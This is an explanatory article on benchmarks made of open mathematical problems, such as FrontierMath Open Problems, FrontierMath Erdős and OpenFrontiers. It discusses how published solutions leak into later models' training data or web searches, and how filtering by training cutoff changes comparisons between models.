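# Open problems as single-use test items for AI

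## What an unsolved problem tests, and what changes when it is solved

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare AI models. Each task, together with the method for checking answers to it, is a test item. In most benchmarks, the people who wrote the questions already know the answers. Some newer benchmarks consist of open problems, which are precisely stated questions with no public solution. Most of these come from mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed solution. A model cannot have memorised a solution that does not exist yet, so it must reach a correct answer some other way. Once somebody publishes a solution, a developer may train a later model on it, and that model may answer correctly only by copying the solution.

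### The hypergraph problem, 2019 to 2026

One open problem has already been used as a test item and then solved. Brian and Larson (2019), in *Choosing between incompatible ideals*, reduced a question about infinite series to a finite puzzle about hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points with a list of groups of those points, and the groups may overlap. H(n) is the largest number of points a hypergraph can have if every point is in at least one group and, for any selection of groups, at most n points lie in exactly one of the selected groups.

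Eight points can be arranged in the groups {1,3,4,5}, {2,3,4,5}, {4,5,6,7} and {4,5,6,8}. If all four groups are selected, four points (1, 2, 7 and 8) lie in exactly one of them. Selecting only the first group also gives four such points, and no selection gives five. So H(4) is at least 8, and Brian and Larson showed that it is exactly 8.

For large n they could only trap H(n) between two bounds, roughly

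½ n log₂ n < H(n) < n ln n + 0.58 n.

The lower and upper bounds grow at the same rate up to a constant factor, but the leading term of the lower bound is only about 72% of the upper bound's. Brian and Larson conjectured that the upper bound has the right leading term. Proving this would require a better way of building hypergraphs.

Several people tried. Jacob Page, a master's student at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, where Brian teaches, wrote his 2021 thesis on the problem and found a construction that raised the lower bound for most values of n. It raised the bound for H(20) from 60 to 64, against an upper bound of 71, but his bounds still grew at the old rate. In 2022 an undergraduate, Lauren Ostrea, settled a single value, H(7) = 17, with a search program that had to run overnight to rule out 18. Brian tells this history in his write-up for Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style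 Problem on Hypergraphs*, where he also explains why a bigger computer would not help. For n = 15, even an optimistically pruned search would face about 10¹⁶³ candidates, which would take about 10¹³⁸ years at 10¹⁸ candidates per second. Checking one candidate is much easier, since an ordinary computer can go through all of the roughly one million selections that twenty groups allow.

This gap between finding and checking made the problem suitable for FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI launched in early 2026. Epoch AI pairs each problem with a verifier, a program that checks a proposed solution without knowing one in advance. For this problem, the task was to write a program that takes any n and outputs a hypergraph larger than the 2019 lower bound by a constant factor, with the improvement already present at n = 15. Brian guessed that five to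 ten mathematicians had made a serious attempt, that an expert would need one to three months, and that the problem was 95 to 99% likely to be solvable as stated. He rated a solution "moderately interesting", the lowest of the benchmark's four grades.

In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got a solution from GPT-5.4 Pro, an OpenAI model, and Brian confirmed it. Epoch AI announced the result in *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. The model's argument went further than the task required. Together with the 2019 upper bound, it yields the exact leading term, as Brian and Larson had conjectured. A public repository, *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, contains the argument in about 6,300 lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Brian said he had "previously wondered if the AI's approach might be possible" but that it had seemed hard to work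 out.

Epoch AI then finished its own harness, the software that gives a model its tools, budget and instructions during a test, and gave other models four attempts each. It reports two successes for GPT-5.4, two for Gemini 3.1 Pro and one for Claude Opus 4.6, but it did not check whether these models could also prove the general result. To find out when the ability first appeared, it ran three older models, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 Thinking, and all three failed every time. Four attempts is a small sample, since a model that succeeds a quarter of the time would still fail all four about a third of the time. The successful models may also have looked up the answer, because a solution existed by the time of these runs and Epoch AI's harness, at least by July, included a web search tool. The older models' failures in the same harness are some evidence against this.

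On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI removed the problem from the benchmark, writing in its change log that "in hindsight" the problem had not met the minimum bar for notability. As Epoch AI described the bar that month, a problem must, among other things, have been posed at least ten years ago. This problem came from a 2019 paper, so it fails that condition, but Epoch AI did not specify in the change log which condition was decisive. The benchmark lost its first AI solution because Epoch AI had changed its mind about how interesting the problem was, and the solution's correctness was never in dispute.

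### Answer keys and what leaks from them

An ordinary exam question has an answer key from the day someone writes it, and so do the questions in the original FrontierMath benchmark, an earlier Epoch AI project. OpenAI commissioned 300 questions for it. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI owns them and has both the statements and the solutions, except for 50 questions that Epoch AI held back. Because more than one organisation had a key, readers of a score have to trust every holder, though this does not show that anyone trained a model on the solutions. The answers to a public benchmark are even more exposed, since anyone can copy them onto a web page that a developer later collects as training text.

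A test item is contaminated when its solution is in a model's training data. The usual defence is to check that the solution was published after the model's training cutoff, the date after which nothing published is supposed to be in that data. This defence is weak for an ordinary exam question, because the solution existed before publication and may have reached the training data privately, but it is much stronger for an open problem. The sixty-eight conjectures in Epoch AI's second benchmark of open problems, FrontierMath Erdős, had no known proof or disproof as of August 2026. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the latest published cutoff of any model it had evaluated by 29 October was June 2026, and no text from before June could have contained a solution that nobody had found by August.

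The verifier does not contain an answer key either. A program that counts how many points lie in exactly one selected group can check whether a hypergraph is good, but it contains no method for building one.

Developers can also train a model on the bare statement of an open problem without revealing the answer. Brian and Larson's paper had been online since 2019, with the definition of H(n), both bounds and the conjecture about which bound was right. A model trained on it would have learned the question and the conjecture, but not the construction. Text around the statement can provide hints of the kind a human mathematician also starts with. In his write-up for the benchmark, Brian suggests that the lower bound is easier to improve and notes that in all known record examples the groups have nearly n points each, or at least on the order of n.

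A problem considered open may already have an unnoticed solution in an old paper, or the literature may contain most of a solution without the mathematicians who tried the problem knowing. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, the post that launched Open Problems, listed the second possibility among its caveats before any model had solved one of the problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) takes up a remark by the mathematician Terence Tao and describes a spectrum. At one end, a model reproduces a complete solution from its training data, which is what people usually mean by contamination. Towards the other end, it recombines known results and techniques, as much legitimate research does. Choosing problems that really are open rules out the first case, but it doesn't establish how much of a given solution is new.

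### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Open Problems began with 14 problems and had 50 after the expansion of 31 July 2026. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board of Thomas Bloom, Daniel Litt and Dan Romik reviews the proposals. Every problem needs a solution that a program can check. The solution is usually a concrete object that is hard to find but easy to test, such as a polynomial with prescribed symmetries. When mathematicians want a construction for every whole number, as with the hypergraphs, the benchmark requires an algorithm. The verifier runs the algorithm on particular numbers for which nobody has a construction. Passing is strong evidence of a general solution, but not proof.

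Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* defines four tiers of notability:

- **Moderately Interesting:** somebody posed the problem at least ten years ago, at least two independent teams have worked on it, and it has connections to broader questions.
- **Solid Result:** a strong researcher in the area would be happy if their typical output addressed problems of this calibre.
- **Major Advance:** a typical mathematician in a broad area, such as number theory, would take note and probably learn the outline of the solution.
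- **Breakthrough:** a typical mathematician in any area would want to know about the result.

When more than one tier seemed plausible for a problem, Epoch AI chose the lower one because it would be disappointing to downgrade the problem after it was solved. The hypergraph problem is an example of this.

When an AI system solves a problem, Epoch AI retires it from the active set, because later AI solutions would not be new discoveries. A problem also stops being a target if humans solve it. A problem that asks for a new record counts as solved after one improvement. Epoch AI may keep testing models against the new record, but not as an official entry, since few people will have tried to beat a record that is only weeks old and it is hard to tell what beating it would mean.

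Because of the retirement rule, Epoch AI does not report a percentage score for individual models. Two models released six months apart would face different sets of problems, and the later one would face those the earlier one had failed to solve. The highest achievable score would also be unknown. A program can confirm that an object has the desired property, but it cannot confirm that no such object exists, so some of the problems may be impossible. Epoch AI estimates that the share of unsolvable problems is very likely at least 10% and probably under 40%. Results can instead be reported by describing what AI systems have solved, for instance several moderately interesting problems but no breakthrough.

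Requiring a checkable object tilts the selection towards combinatorics and number theory. It also excludes most of the questions mathematicians ask, because a typical open problem calls for a proof of a general statement. Writing a verifier for an unsolved problem is also difficult. Epoch AI tests each verifier on related problems with known solutions, but still withdrew two problems on 31 July because their verifiers would not have recognised correct solutions reliably enough.

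### FrontierMath Erdős

The second benchmark asks for complete proofs, so it doesn't need special-purpose verifiers. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed hundreds of problems, which Bloom collects on a website. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark on 1 September 2026, the site listed 1,217 problems, of which 652 were unsolved. Bloom selected 65 of the unsolved problems, containing 68 separate conjectures. He chose problems for which a human's proof or disproof would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He calls the choice personal and subjective, and seven of the problems concern a single topic, sets of integers whose pairwise sums are all different.

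Each conjecture is stated in Lean, and a model must submit a Lean proof of it or of its negation. A false conjecture is therefore still a fair task, which removes most of the impossible items found in Open Problems. Some might remain, because a conjecture might be neither provable nor refutable from Lean's axioms. A program named Comparator checks that the submission proves exactly the stated conjecture, with no extra assumptions, and replays the whole proof through Lean's core. The people running the test can therefore know that a proof is correct without understanding it or even reading it.

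Every model gets one attempt per conjecture, $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access but can use a stored collection of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022. Because the list of conjectures and the conditions are fixed, Epoch AI can report percentages for this test. In the first round, the best of five models resolved 3% of the conjectures.

Requiring proofs in Lean makes the benchmark's results more certain, but it also adds work. A model may find a correct argument and run out of money while translating it into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an extreme case from outside the benchmark. An OpenAI model's resolution of a famous Erdős problem about unit distances took 18 pages of ordinary prose, while the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to prove a deep theorem that the prose version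 could cite. A failure on FrontierMath Erdős can therefore mean that a model had no idea how to solve the problem, or that it had a good idea but could not write it out in time. In Open Problems, the model only has to submit the object the problem asks for.

### Newness, difficulty and discovery

A published solution changes a test item in more than one way, and the changes do not all happen at the same time or for the same models.

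A solved problem can still be new to a model released before the solution. GPT-5.2 Pro was already available when Epoch AI launched Open Problems, so the solution of March 2026 cannot have been in its training data. The hypergraph problem is still new to models of that age, as long as they cannot search the web during the test. Epoch AI relied on this when it tested older models to see which could have solved the problem first. The method works only while a developer keeps the old model running. Epoch AI wanted to include Gemini 3 Pro but could not, because Google had withdrawn it.

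Until a problem is solved, estimates of its difficulty are guesses. The contributors to the first 14 problems estimated how long the best-placed mathematician would need for an even chance of success. The shortest estimate was one to four weeks and the longest was three to ten years, and many contributors warned that these numbers might be no better than noise. Romik, in his commentary for Epoch AI, calls a problem's open status "a strong, honest signal" of its difficulty. Bloom is more guarded there, and points out that mathematicians have often misjudged how hard a problem was until somebody found a short, simple proof.

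The record on Erdős problems supports Bloom's caution. Many of the first ones that AI systems solved were obscure, and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The more people have tried to solve an open problem, the stronger the evidence that it is hard, and people may have spent very little effort on a neglected one. Both benchmarks therefore require evidence of earlier attempts or an expert's judgement of the problem's standing.

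Once a problem is solved, people no longer have to guess how hard it is. They can check how long the argument is, which tools it uses, and whether a specialist had already partly seen it. They also know that the task was possible. When GPT-5.2 failed on the hypergraph problem after March 2026, the failure could not be explained by the lack of a solution, as it might have been in January. In this respect, a solved item is a better test of an older model than an unsolved one. However, the people who choose items can no longer claim to have picked the problem without knowing whether it would turn out easy, and the hypergraph problem shows how their opinion of an item may change after they see the answer.

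As soon as an open problem is solved, solving it again adds little to knowledge, whichever model does it. Mathematicians learned something new about H(n) from the solution that Barreto and Price obtained. GPT-5.4 produced a working construction in Epoch AI's harness soon afterwards. It may have done so entirely by its own reasoning, but mathematics would still have gained little unless its argument was different.

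Epoch AI has given two reasons for retiring a problem once it is solved. In its launch post, it argued that any future system could look up the published solution, but this does not apply to an older model without web access. By July 2026, its stated reason was that later solutions would not be discoveries, which applies to every model, even one that solves the problem without seeing the published solution. Once a problem has been solved, it can no longer show whether AI is advancing mathematics, but it can still test whether a particular model can reason through a hard problem, as long as the solution can be kept from that model.

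## How a published solution reaches later models

People who solve an open problem usually post a preprint, put a Lean proof in a public repository, or write to the website that lists the problem. Developers may later collect these texts as training data, and a model with web access can read them during a test. If an AI system found the solution, its developer also has the full transcript of the system's work and can train a later model on it before anyone outside has seen it. Even a page that mentions the result without giving the solution can help a model, especially if it reveals whether the conjecture was proved or disproved.

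### Training data

Developers take much of their training text from the public web. For *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) indexed 46 terabytes of such text from two training datasets and three early-2025 web crawls. They then searched it for questions from 24 common benchmarks, cutting each question into overlapping 50-character strings and calling it "dirty" if at least 80% of the strings appeared in the text. Twelve benchmarks had more than trivial contamination, and the share of dirty questions reached 40% for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test. Most dirty questions appeared with the correct answer.

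Epoch AI warns on the FrontierMath Erdős web page that a proof can take the same route. By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the benchmark's 68 conjectures. The page links to Lean proofs and transcripts from some of Epoch AI's successful attempts, and to over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. A developer who crawls the page and follows its links will therefore collect solutions to the benchmark's items.

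### The developer's own records

*OpenFrontiers* (Yao, Wang and Zhang, 2026) collects 110 mathematical problems that were still open in 2026 and have since been solved, though a few of the solutions still await verification. For 55 of the problems, the solution materials credit an AI system with the key mathematics. OpenAI's models have 46 of these credits, Anthropic's 5, Google's 4 and Harmonic's 3, and some solutions credit more than one.

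For these problems, the publication date is a poor guide to when the developer's later models could have learned the solution, because the developer had the transcript first. It may have used that transcript, or other text by the model that solved the problem, to train the next one. As a precaution, Yao and colleagues therefore assume that a model has in effect seen any solution from its own lineage, the family of models from the same developer. They present no evidence that a developer trained on any particular transcript, and outsiders cannot check.

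### Status pages and hints

Many open problems are yes-or-no questions. In the Lean versions that Yao and colleagues use, the solver replaces a placeholder with True or False and then proves that this answer is right. A model that already has the answer can spend all its time proving it instead of trying to both prove and refute the statement. The answer also shows that a solution exists, which may lead the model to keep trying.

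The problem files contained such hints. Many of the Lean statements come from Formal Conjectures, a public library of open problems maintained by Google DeepMind, and at least 35 of the original files recorded the answer to a solved problem. Yao and colleagues kept these files out of the test environment. They also rewrote the comments in 47 of their own files, turning titles that asserted a result into questions and deleting background sentences that hinted at the solution. They gave each problem a neutral number in a scrambled order and linked to versions of Wikipedia pages from before the solution.

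Search tools can leak information too. A search engine indexes the current text of a page, so a query may find an old page because of something an editor added after the solution appeared. A bibliographic index may attach a new abstract to the record of an old preprint. In tests that let models search only older literature, the researchers checked every search result against the older version of the page and excluded preprint records from the bibliographic index.

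Yao and colleagues count a problem as solved only if the model also proves the answer, because a guess at a yes-or-no question is right half the time. They did not test models that had access to a problem's status but nothing else about its solution, so nobody knows how much that information helps.

### The OpenFrontiers experiment

In October 2026, Yao and colleagues reported an experiment comparing what models can do with and without access to published solutions. They started from a collection of 12,151 records of open problems, built a benchmark of 200 problems with Lean statements, and chose 50 of these for the test. Ten were still open, and the other 40 had solutions from 2026, including the unit-distance problem mentioned above. AI systems had produced the key mathematics for 27 of the 40, including 21 by OpenAI's models alone, and humans had produced it for the other 13. Public Lean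 proofs existed for 34 of the 40.

The seven models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6.1-sol and GPT-6-luna from OpenAI, and four models that anyone can download: Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. Each model made one attempt per problem in each of three conditions:

- **Closed-book:** the model can look nothing up.
- **Frozen retrieval:** the model can search preprints, Wikipedia, a bibliographic index and the question-and-answer site MathOverflow, but only for text that was public before 6 January 2026.
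- **Live web:** the model can search and read today's internet, and the harness logs every address it visits.

Each attempt could last up to three hours. The model worked in a sealed environment with Python, Lean and Lean's mathematical library, so it could compile its own proofs and correct them. A problem counted as solved only if a Lean proof passed two independent checkers, one of them Comparator, which Epoch AI also uses for FrontierMath Erdős.

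The researchers ran everything under two protocols. Under the native protocol, an attempt ended when the model stopped working, and several models stopped almost immediately. The median closed-book attempt took 0.3 minutes for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 3.1 minutes for GPT-6.1-sol. Under the continuation protocol, the harness reopened the same session with a message that gave the remaining time, the state of the submission and some concrete work to try. It repeated this until a proof passed a preliminary check, time ran out, or the model went 20 rounds in a row without using a tool. The preliminary check compiled the proof but did not use the reference answer, so it could not reveal the correct answer to the model.

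The table gives the number of problems solved out of 40, first under the native protocol and then under the continuation protocol.

| Model | Closed-book | Frozen retrieval | Live web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 / 4 | 1 / 3 | 6 / 24 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 2 / 7 | 2 / 5 | 15 / 27 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 4 / 16 |
| Kimi-K3 | 2 / 3 | 2 / 2 | 15 / 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | 2 / 0 | 2 / 2 | 15 / 13 |
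| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 / 3 | 3 / 3 | 13 / 15 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 2 |

Across both protocols, the models made a combined 560 attempts at solved problems in each condition. They succeeded in 28 attempts closed-book (5%), 25 with frozen retrieval (4%) and 181 with the live web (32%). Access to the older literature made no visible difference.

Three easy problems account for 44 of the 53 solutions found without the live web. Humans had solved all three with short constructions, and the researchers had given them the lowest importance rating in the set. Of the 21 problems with the highest rating, the models solved only one without the live web, and only once.

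With live web access, 167 of the 181 solutions came from attempts that had fetched a known solution, often with a Lean proof that the model could adapt. Yao and colleagues therefore treat this condition as a measure of how easy the answers are to find. Using a published solution still took some persistence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 6 problems when it could stop at any time and 24 when the harness kept reopening the session. Even the best run, by GPT-6.1-sol, left 13 problems unsolved.

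A recent solution date does not protect an item when the model has live web access. Thirty of the 40 problems had solutions that appeared outside Anthropic after Claude Sonnet 5.5's cutoff, so its training data should not have contained them. The model solved 3 of these 30 closed-book under the continuation protocol, and 18 with the live web.

In three live-web runs, each with a different model, both checkers accepted a proof of one of the ten problems listed as open before any human review. This never happened in closed-book or frozen-retrieval runs. According to the researchers, no model solved an open problem without a published solution, so their list had probably gone out of date.

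### Erdős problem 152

Erdős problem 152 shows how a model gets from a status page to a proof. The problem concerns Sidon sets, which are sets of integers whose pairwise sums are all different. For example, {1, 2, 5} is a Sidon set with the sums 2, 3, 4, 6, 7 and 10, including each number added to itself. The sum 10 is isolated because neither 9 nor 11 is a sum, and the problem asks how many isolated sums a large Sidon set must have. An AI system from Google DeepMind solved the problem, and a Lean proof has been public since 3 April 2026.

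The seven models failed in all 28 attempts at this problem without the live web. With the live web, they succeeded in 11 of 14 attempts. Bloom's website is meant to show mathematicians which problems are still open, and the forum thread attached to this problem's page links to the proof. In each of the 11 successful attempts, the model had opened the page or the thread.

The earliest training cutoff that Yao and colleagues list for the seven models is in June 2026. The Lean proof had been online for more than two months by then, yet no model reproduced it when tested closed-book.

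### Solutions older than the cutoff

A strict rule would discard an item as soon as its solution is older than a model's cutoff. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the strongest counterexample in the experiment. Its listed cutoff is 10 September 2026, and 35 of the 40 solutions had appeared by then, but it solved only 3 problems closed-book under either protocol. Two of these were among the 35, and one was among the other five.

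The other downloadable models had similar results. Across both protocols, the four models together made 174 closed-book attempts at problems whose solutions were older than their listed cutoffs, and succeeded in 4 (2%). They made 146 attempts at problems with newer solutions and succeeded in 9 (6%). The three easy problems raise the rate for newer solutions, because their solutions all date from September 2026, after the listed cutoffs of three of the four models. The results show no sign that the models were reciting solutions they had learned.

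The developers of these four models have published no cutoffs, however, so Yao and colleagues used each model's release date. Developers must stop collecting data before release, sometimes months before. If DeepSeek's data had ended on 30 June, the cutoff used for the OpenAI and Anthropic models, only 8 of the 40 solutions would have been old enough to be in it. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish a model that never saw a proof from one that saw it and learned little from it.

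GPT-6.1-sol's results are harder to interpret. Under the continuation protocol, it solved 7 problems closed-book, more than any other model. Three of these were among the 25 problems that the researchers set aside for OpenAI models because the solution came from OpenAI or appeared before the end of June. GPT-6.1-sol may have learned something from those solutions, or it may be the strongest of the seven models. Its success rate was lower on the problems set aside (3 of 25) than on the rest (4 of 15). This is only weak evidence against the first explanation, because humans solved all three easy problems in September, which places them among the other 15.

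### How many copies a model needs

Researchers can study exposure more directly by training models themselves and controlling how often a text appears in the data. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (*How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, 2024) did this with multiple-choice questions and their answers. Their largest model had 1.6 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. It correctly answered 52% of questions that were not in its training data, 68% of those included 4 times, 82% of those included 12 times and 95% of those included 144 times. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (*Hubble*, 2025) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters and found that accuracy on three test sets was higher when the training data included just one copy of each test item.

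A model needs only a slight preference for the right option to pick it from a short list, but writing out a solution takes many correct steps in a row. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models (up to 344 million parameters) on text that included competition problems with worked solutions. Even one copy made nearly all the models better at predicting the text of the solutions, but with up to 10 copies they still solved almost none of the problems. At around 100 copies, their scores jumped to the maximum. Longer solutions were harder to reproduce. When the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, the gains disappeared.

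Proofs of open problems are often much longer than competition solutions, so experiments with books are a closer comparison. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) inserted book excerpts into training data between 1 and 128 times, with 500 excerpts at each exposure level. They then gave the models the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of an excerpt to continue. With fewer than 8 exposures, no model reproduced more than 50 tokens exactly. The largest model, with 8 billion parameters, reproduced 8,000 tokens without an error for 46 of the 500 excerpts at 32 exposures and for 248 at 128 exposures. The model with 1 billion parameters did not do this for any excerpt.

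The models recalled an excerpt best when the prompt was its opening, placed where they had seen it in training. Recall dropped sharply when the prompt came from later in the excerpt. A model tested on an open problem gets instructions and a formal statement instead of the first lines of a paper, so it has a weaker cue than the models in this experiment had.

Models also forget text they were trained on. Bordt and colleagues contaminated a partly trained 7-billion-parameter model with four copies of several test sets, which raised its accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After they trained it on other text for 13% of the remaining training time, 87% of the gain disappeared. In a smaller model, enough fresh text removed even the effect of 144 copies. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicates the forgetting, but reports that the effect of 144 copies remained statistically significant.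 Wei and colleagues found that their models forgot texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training and remembered texts from the last quarter best. A model trained on five times as much text also remembered less from the same number of copies.

All of these models are small compared with the ones people test on open problems. According to the literature review in *FictionalQA* (2025), larger models memorise more and need fewer repetitions. But developers also train larger models on far more text, which dilutes any single document, so the thresholds from small models could be too high or too low for them.

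Two tests of larger models suggest that one exposure rarely leaves an exact memory. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes giving the model the first half of 965 documents from the last portion of its training data, where memory should be freshest. On average, the model's continuations were worded differently from the originals, though some came very close. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7's recall of 180 published papers. The model claimed to recall 14 of them, but when asked for the size of the main effect, it never came within 0.2 of the published value, on a scale where 0.2 is conventionally a small effect. This second test is weaker evidence because it relies on the model's own account and the researchers could not know how often the papers occurred in its training data.

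### Proofs published once and proofs copied widely

If these results carry over, a model is unlikely to reproduce word for word a long Lean proof that appears in only one repository. The proof of the hypergraph result has about 6,300 lines, far more than the longest passage in the book experiment. But a model can benefit from a proof without reproducing it exactly. In the OpenFrontiers experiment, models could compile their attempts and repair mistakes, so remembering one lemma or the main construction might have been enough. The memorisation experiments did not test whether a half-remembered idea helps a model that can work on a problem for hours.

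Solutions also differ in how much a model has to remember. A counterexample may be a short list of numbers, and the answer to a yes-or-no question is a single word. Wei and colleagues' models sometimes learned similarly short answers from one copy. Even one publication could therefore matter for a problem whose solution is a small object that a program can check. A model needs to see more copies of a long argument, unless a simple idea makes the rest easy to work out.

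A famous solution will appear in many more places, such as blog posts, lecture notes and encyclopedia articles. These appearances are hard to count. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) explains that searches for exact copies give only a minimum count, because they miss a sentence whose punctuation or line breaks have changed. They also miss every retelling in different words.

The evidence on retellings is mixed. When Wei and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of test questions, the models still failed on the original wording. But models trained on paraphrased biographies learned the facts well enough to answer new questions about the people. When given only a person's name, their larger model did better after training on many paraphrases than on the same number of identical copies. Retellings of a proof might similarly teach a model the answer and the main idea but leave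 it unable to write out the details.

These counts cover only text that developers collect from the web. A developer that has a transcript can include it in training many times and at a late stage, and both make the model more likely to remember it. The number of public copies is therefore a poor guide to how much a model has learned of solutions from its own lineage.

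## Comparing models after some items have been solved

Outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data, so two benchmarks use date comparisons to identify which solved problems a model may have seen. FrontierMath Erdős keeps one set of problems for all models, while OpenFrontiers gives each model its own set.

### Filtering by training cutoff

Adamczewski and Bloom propose correcting future comparisons on FrontierMath Erdős by dropping every conjecture resolved before a model's training cutoff and comparing all models on the rest. Adamczewski had suggested the same rule a little earlier in *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of 492 conjectures about integer sequences. Another team's AI system had already resolved 44 such conjectures, but the models he tested had training cutoffs before that team published its results.

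A resolved conjecture has to be removed from the test, no matter who resolved it or at what cost. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, disproved Erdős problem 1 during its official run, but the attempt cost $405, which is over the $300 limit, so the disproof does not count towards the model's score. The conjecture still has to be removed because a later model could learn the disproof.

On 23 November 2026, the benchmark's web page still showed the 29 October count of 17 solved conjectures out of 68, but Epoch AI updates the list by hand and may have missed newer solutions. All 17 solutions are newer than the June cutoff of the most recently trained models evaluated by 29 October, so the filter leaves all 68 conjectures usable for those models.

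### A model with a cutoff in November 2026

This example applies the rule and is not a published finding. If a developer releases a model with a cutoff of 30 November 2026, and nobody solves another conjecture before that date, dropping the 17 solved conjectures leaves 51.

GPT-6 Astra officially resolved 2 of the 68 conjectures, problems 74 and 126. Both are among the 17 solved before the cutoff, so excluding those 17 lowers its score from 3% to zero. Every other run that finished before the cutoff also scores zero on the remaining 51, however good the model was, because any conjecture it solved is excluded too.

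If the new model solves three of the 51 remaining conjectures, it has done something nobody had done before. But the difference between three and zero exaggerates its lead over GPT-6 Astra, because the 51 exclude everything GPT-6 Astra solved. Luck also affects the scores. In extra attempts with larger budgets and different settings, GPT-6 Astra proved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each, so it might solve some of the 51 on another try. Epoch AI could rerun it on all of them for at most $15,300.

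If the new model solves none of the 51, it ties with every earlier run on that set, even if it could have solved all 17 dropped conjectures without having seen their solutions. Anyone who compared its 0% with GPT-6 Astra's original 3% might conclude that models had become worse, although the two models took different tests.

The new test is probably also harder, because people and AI systems tend to solve the easier conjectures first. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) describes a similar effect in ordinary benchmarks, where easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data and the hard items provide most of the remaining evidence. The link between easiness and leaking is more direct for open problems, since a solution can only leak after somebody has found it.

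The harder items that remain unsolved may still be solvable. Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra two to five attempts at each of 56 conjectures, 172 attempts in total, and it solved none. By 29 October, others had solved at least five of the 56.

A smaller set also makes every score less certain. Epoch AI reports a standard error with each score, which measures how much the score would typically vary by chance. For a model with a success rate p on n conjectures, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). This formula gives zero when a model solves nothing, so an upper limit on the model's success rate is more useful in that case. At the 95% confidence level, that limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

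Ranking two new models is harder still. Only the conjectures that exactly one of them solves can separate them. If the models are equally good, each such conjecture is equally likely to have been solved by either one. With five such conjectures, the same model would have solved all of them one time in 16, and with six, one time in 32. To rank higher by the usual 5% standard, a model therefore needs at least six solutions that the other lacks.

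| Conjectures left | Standard error at a 10% success rate | Upper limit after no solutions | Score of a model with six solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68 | 3.6 points | 4.3% | 9% |
| 51 | 4.2 points | 5.7% | 12% |
| 30 | 5.5 points | 9.5% | 20% |
| 15 | 7.7 points | 18% | 40% |
| 5 | 13.4 points | 45% | not possible |

Going from 68 conjectures to 51 has a limited effect by itself on comparisons between models. Low scores are a larger problem. A model needs to score 12% on the remaining 51 to have six solutions, and the best model in the first round scored 3% on the full set.

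These figures also assume that the conjectures are independent and equally difficult, which they are not. Three of the 68 concern the number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance one share a colour. This number is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and each value has its own conjecture. Proving one would disprove the other two, so one discovery could give a model three successes or remove three items from the set. Adamczewski and Bloom also note that one new insight might settle all seven problems about Sidon sets, although they would find that surprising.

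### Excluding a developer's own solutions

In OpenFrontiers, Yao and colleagues remove problems with solutions dated on or before a model's cutoff, and problems for which a model from the same lineage produced the key mathematics.

With a cutoff of 30 June 2026, the first filter removes 8 of the 40 solved problems and leaves 32. All 32 can be used to test a model from a developer with no solutions in the set. Anthropic's models produced the key mathematics for 2 of the 32, so 30 remain for testing an Anthropic model. OpenAI's models produced it for 17, so only 15 remain for an OpenAI model. Yao and colleagues anticipated this when they chose the 40 problems, so they capped the number of OpenAI solutions at 21.

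The lineage filter would already matter for FrontierMath Erdős. GPT-6 Astra resolved five of the 68 conjectures across all of Epoch AI's attempts. For a new OpenAI model with a June cutoff, the date filter alone would leave all 68, but the two filters together would leave at most 63.

The drawback is that models from different developers are scored on different problems. In the closed-book test where the harness kept reopening the session, GPT-6.1-sol solved 4 of its 15 eligible problems and Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 3 of its 30. The rates are 27% and 10%, although GPT-6.1-sol solved only one more problem. Both sets include the three easy problems with short human solutions, so a model that solved only those three would score 20% on the OpenAI set and 10% on the Anthropic set.

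Yao and colleagues report the number of eligible problems next to each result, so readers can see that it differs between models. A fairer comparison would use only problems that are eligible for every model being compared. GPT-6.1-sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 have 13 such problems in common. All seven models in the experiment have at most five in common, because DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has only five eligible problems.

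### Errors in the dates

Filtering by date depends on cutoffs that developers report themselves. When a developer reported none, Yao and colleagues used the model's release date instead. This is cautious, but it can exclude many problems. It leaves DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash with 5, whereas a cutoff of 30 June would have left 32.

A small error in a model's cutoff date can matter when many solutions appear together. OpenAI's October release solved many of the FrontierMath Erdős conjectures at once. These would still be usable test items for a model with a cutoff just before the release, but not for one with a cutoff just after it.

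A published cutoff may also describe only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns from large amounts of general text. Developers then train the model further on selected material, which may be newer. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026), a taxonomy of the ways test items leak, lists both stages as possible routes. A model with a stated cutoff in June could therefore have been trained on a proof from October.

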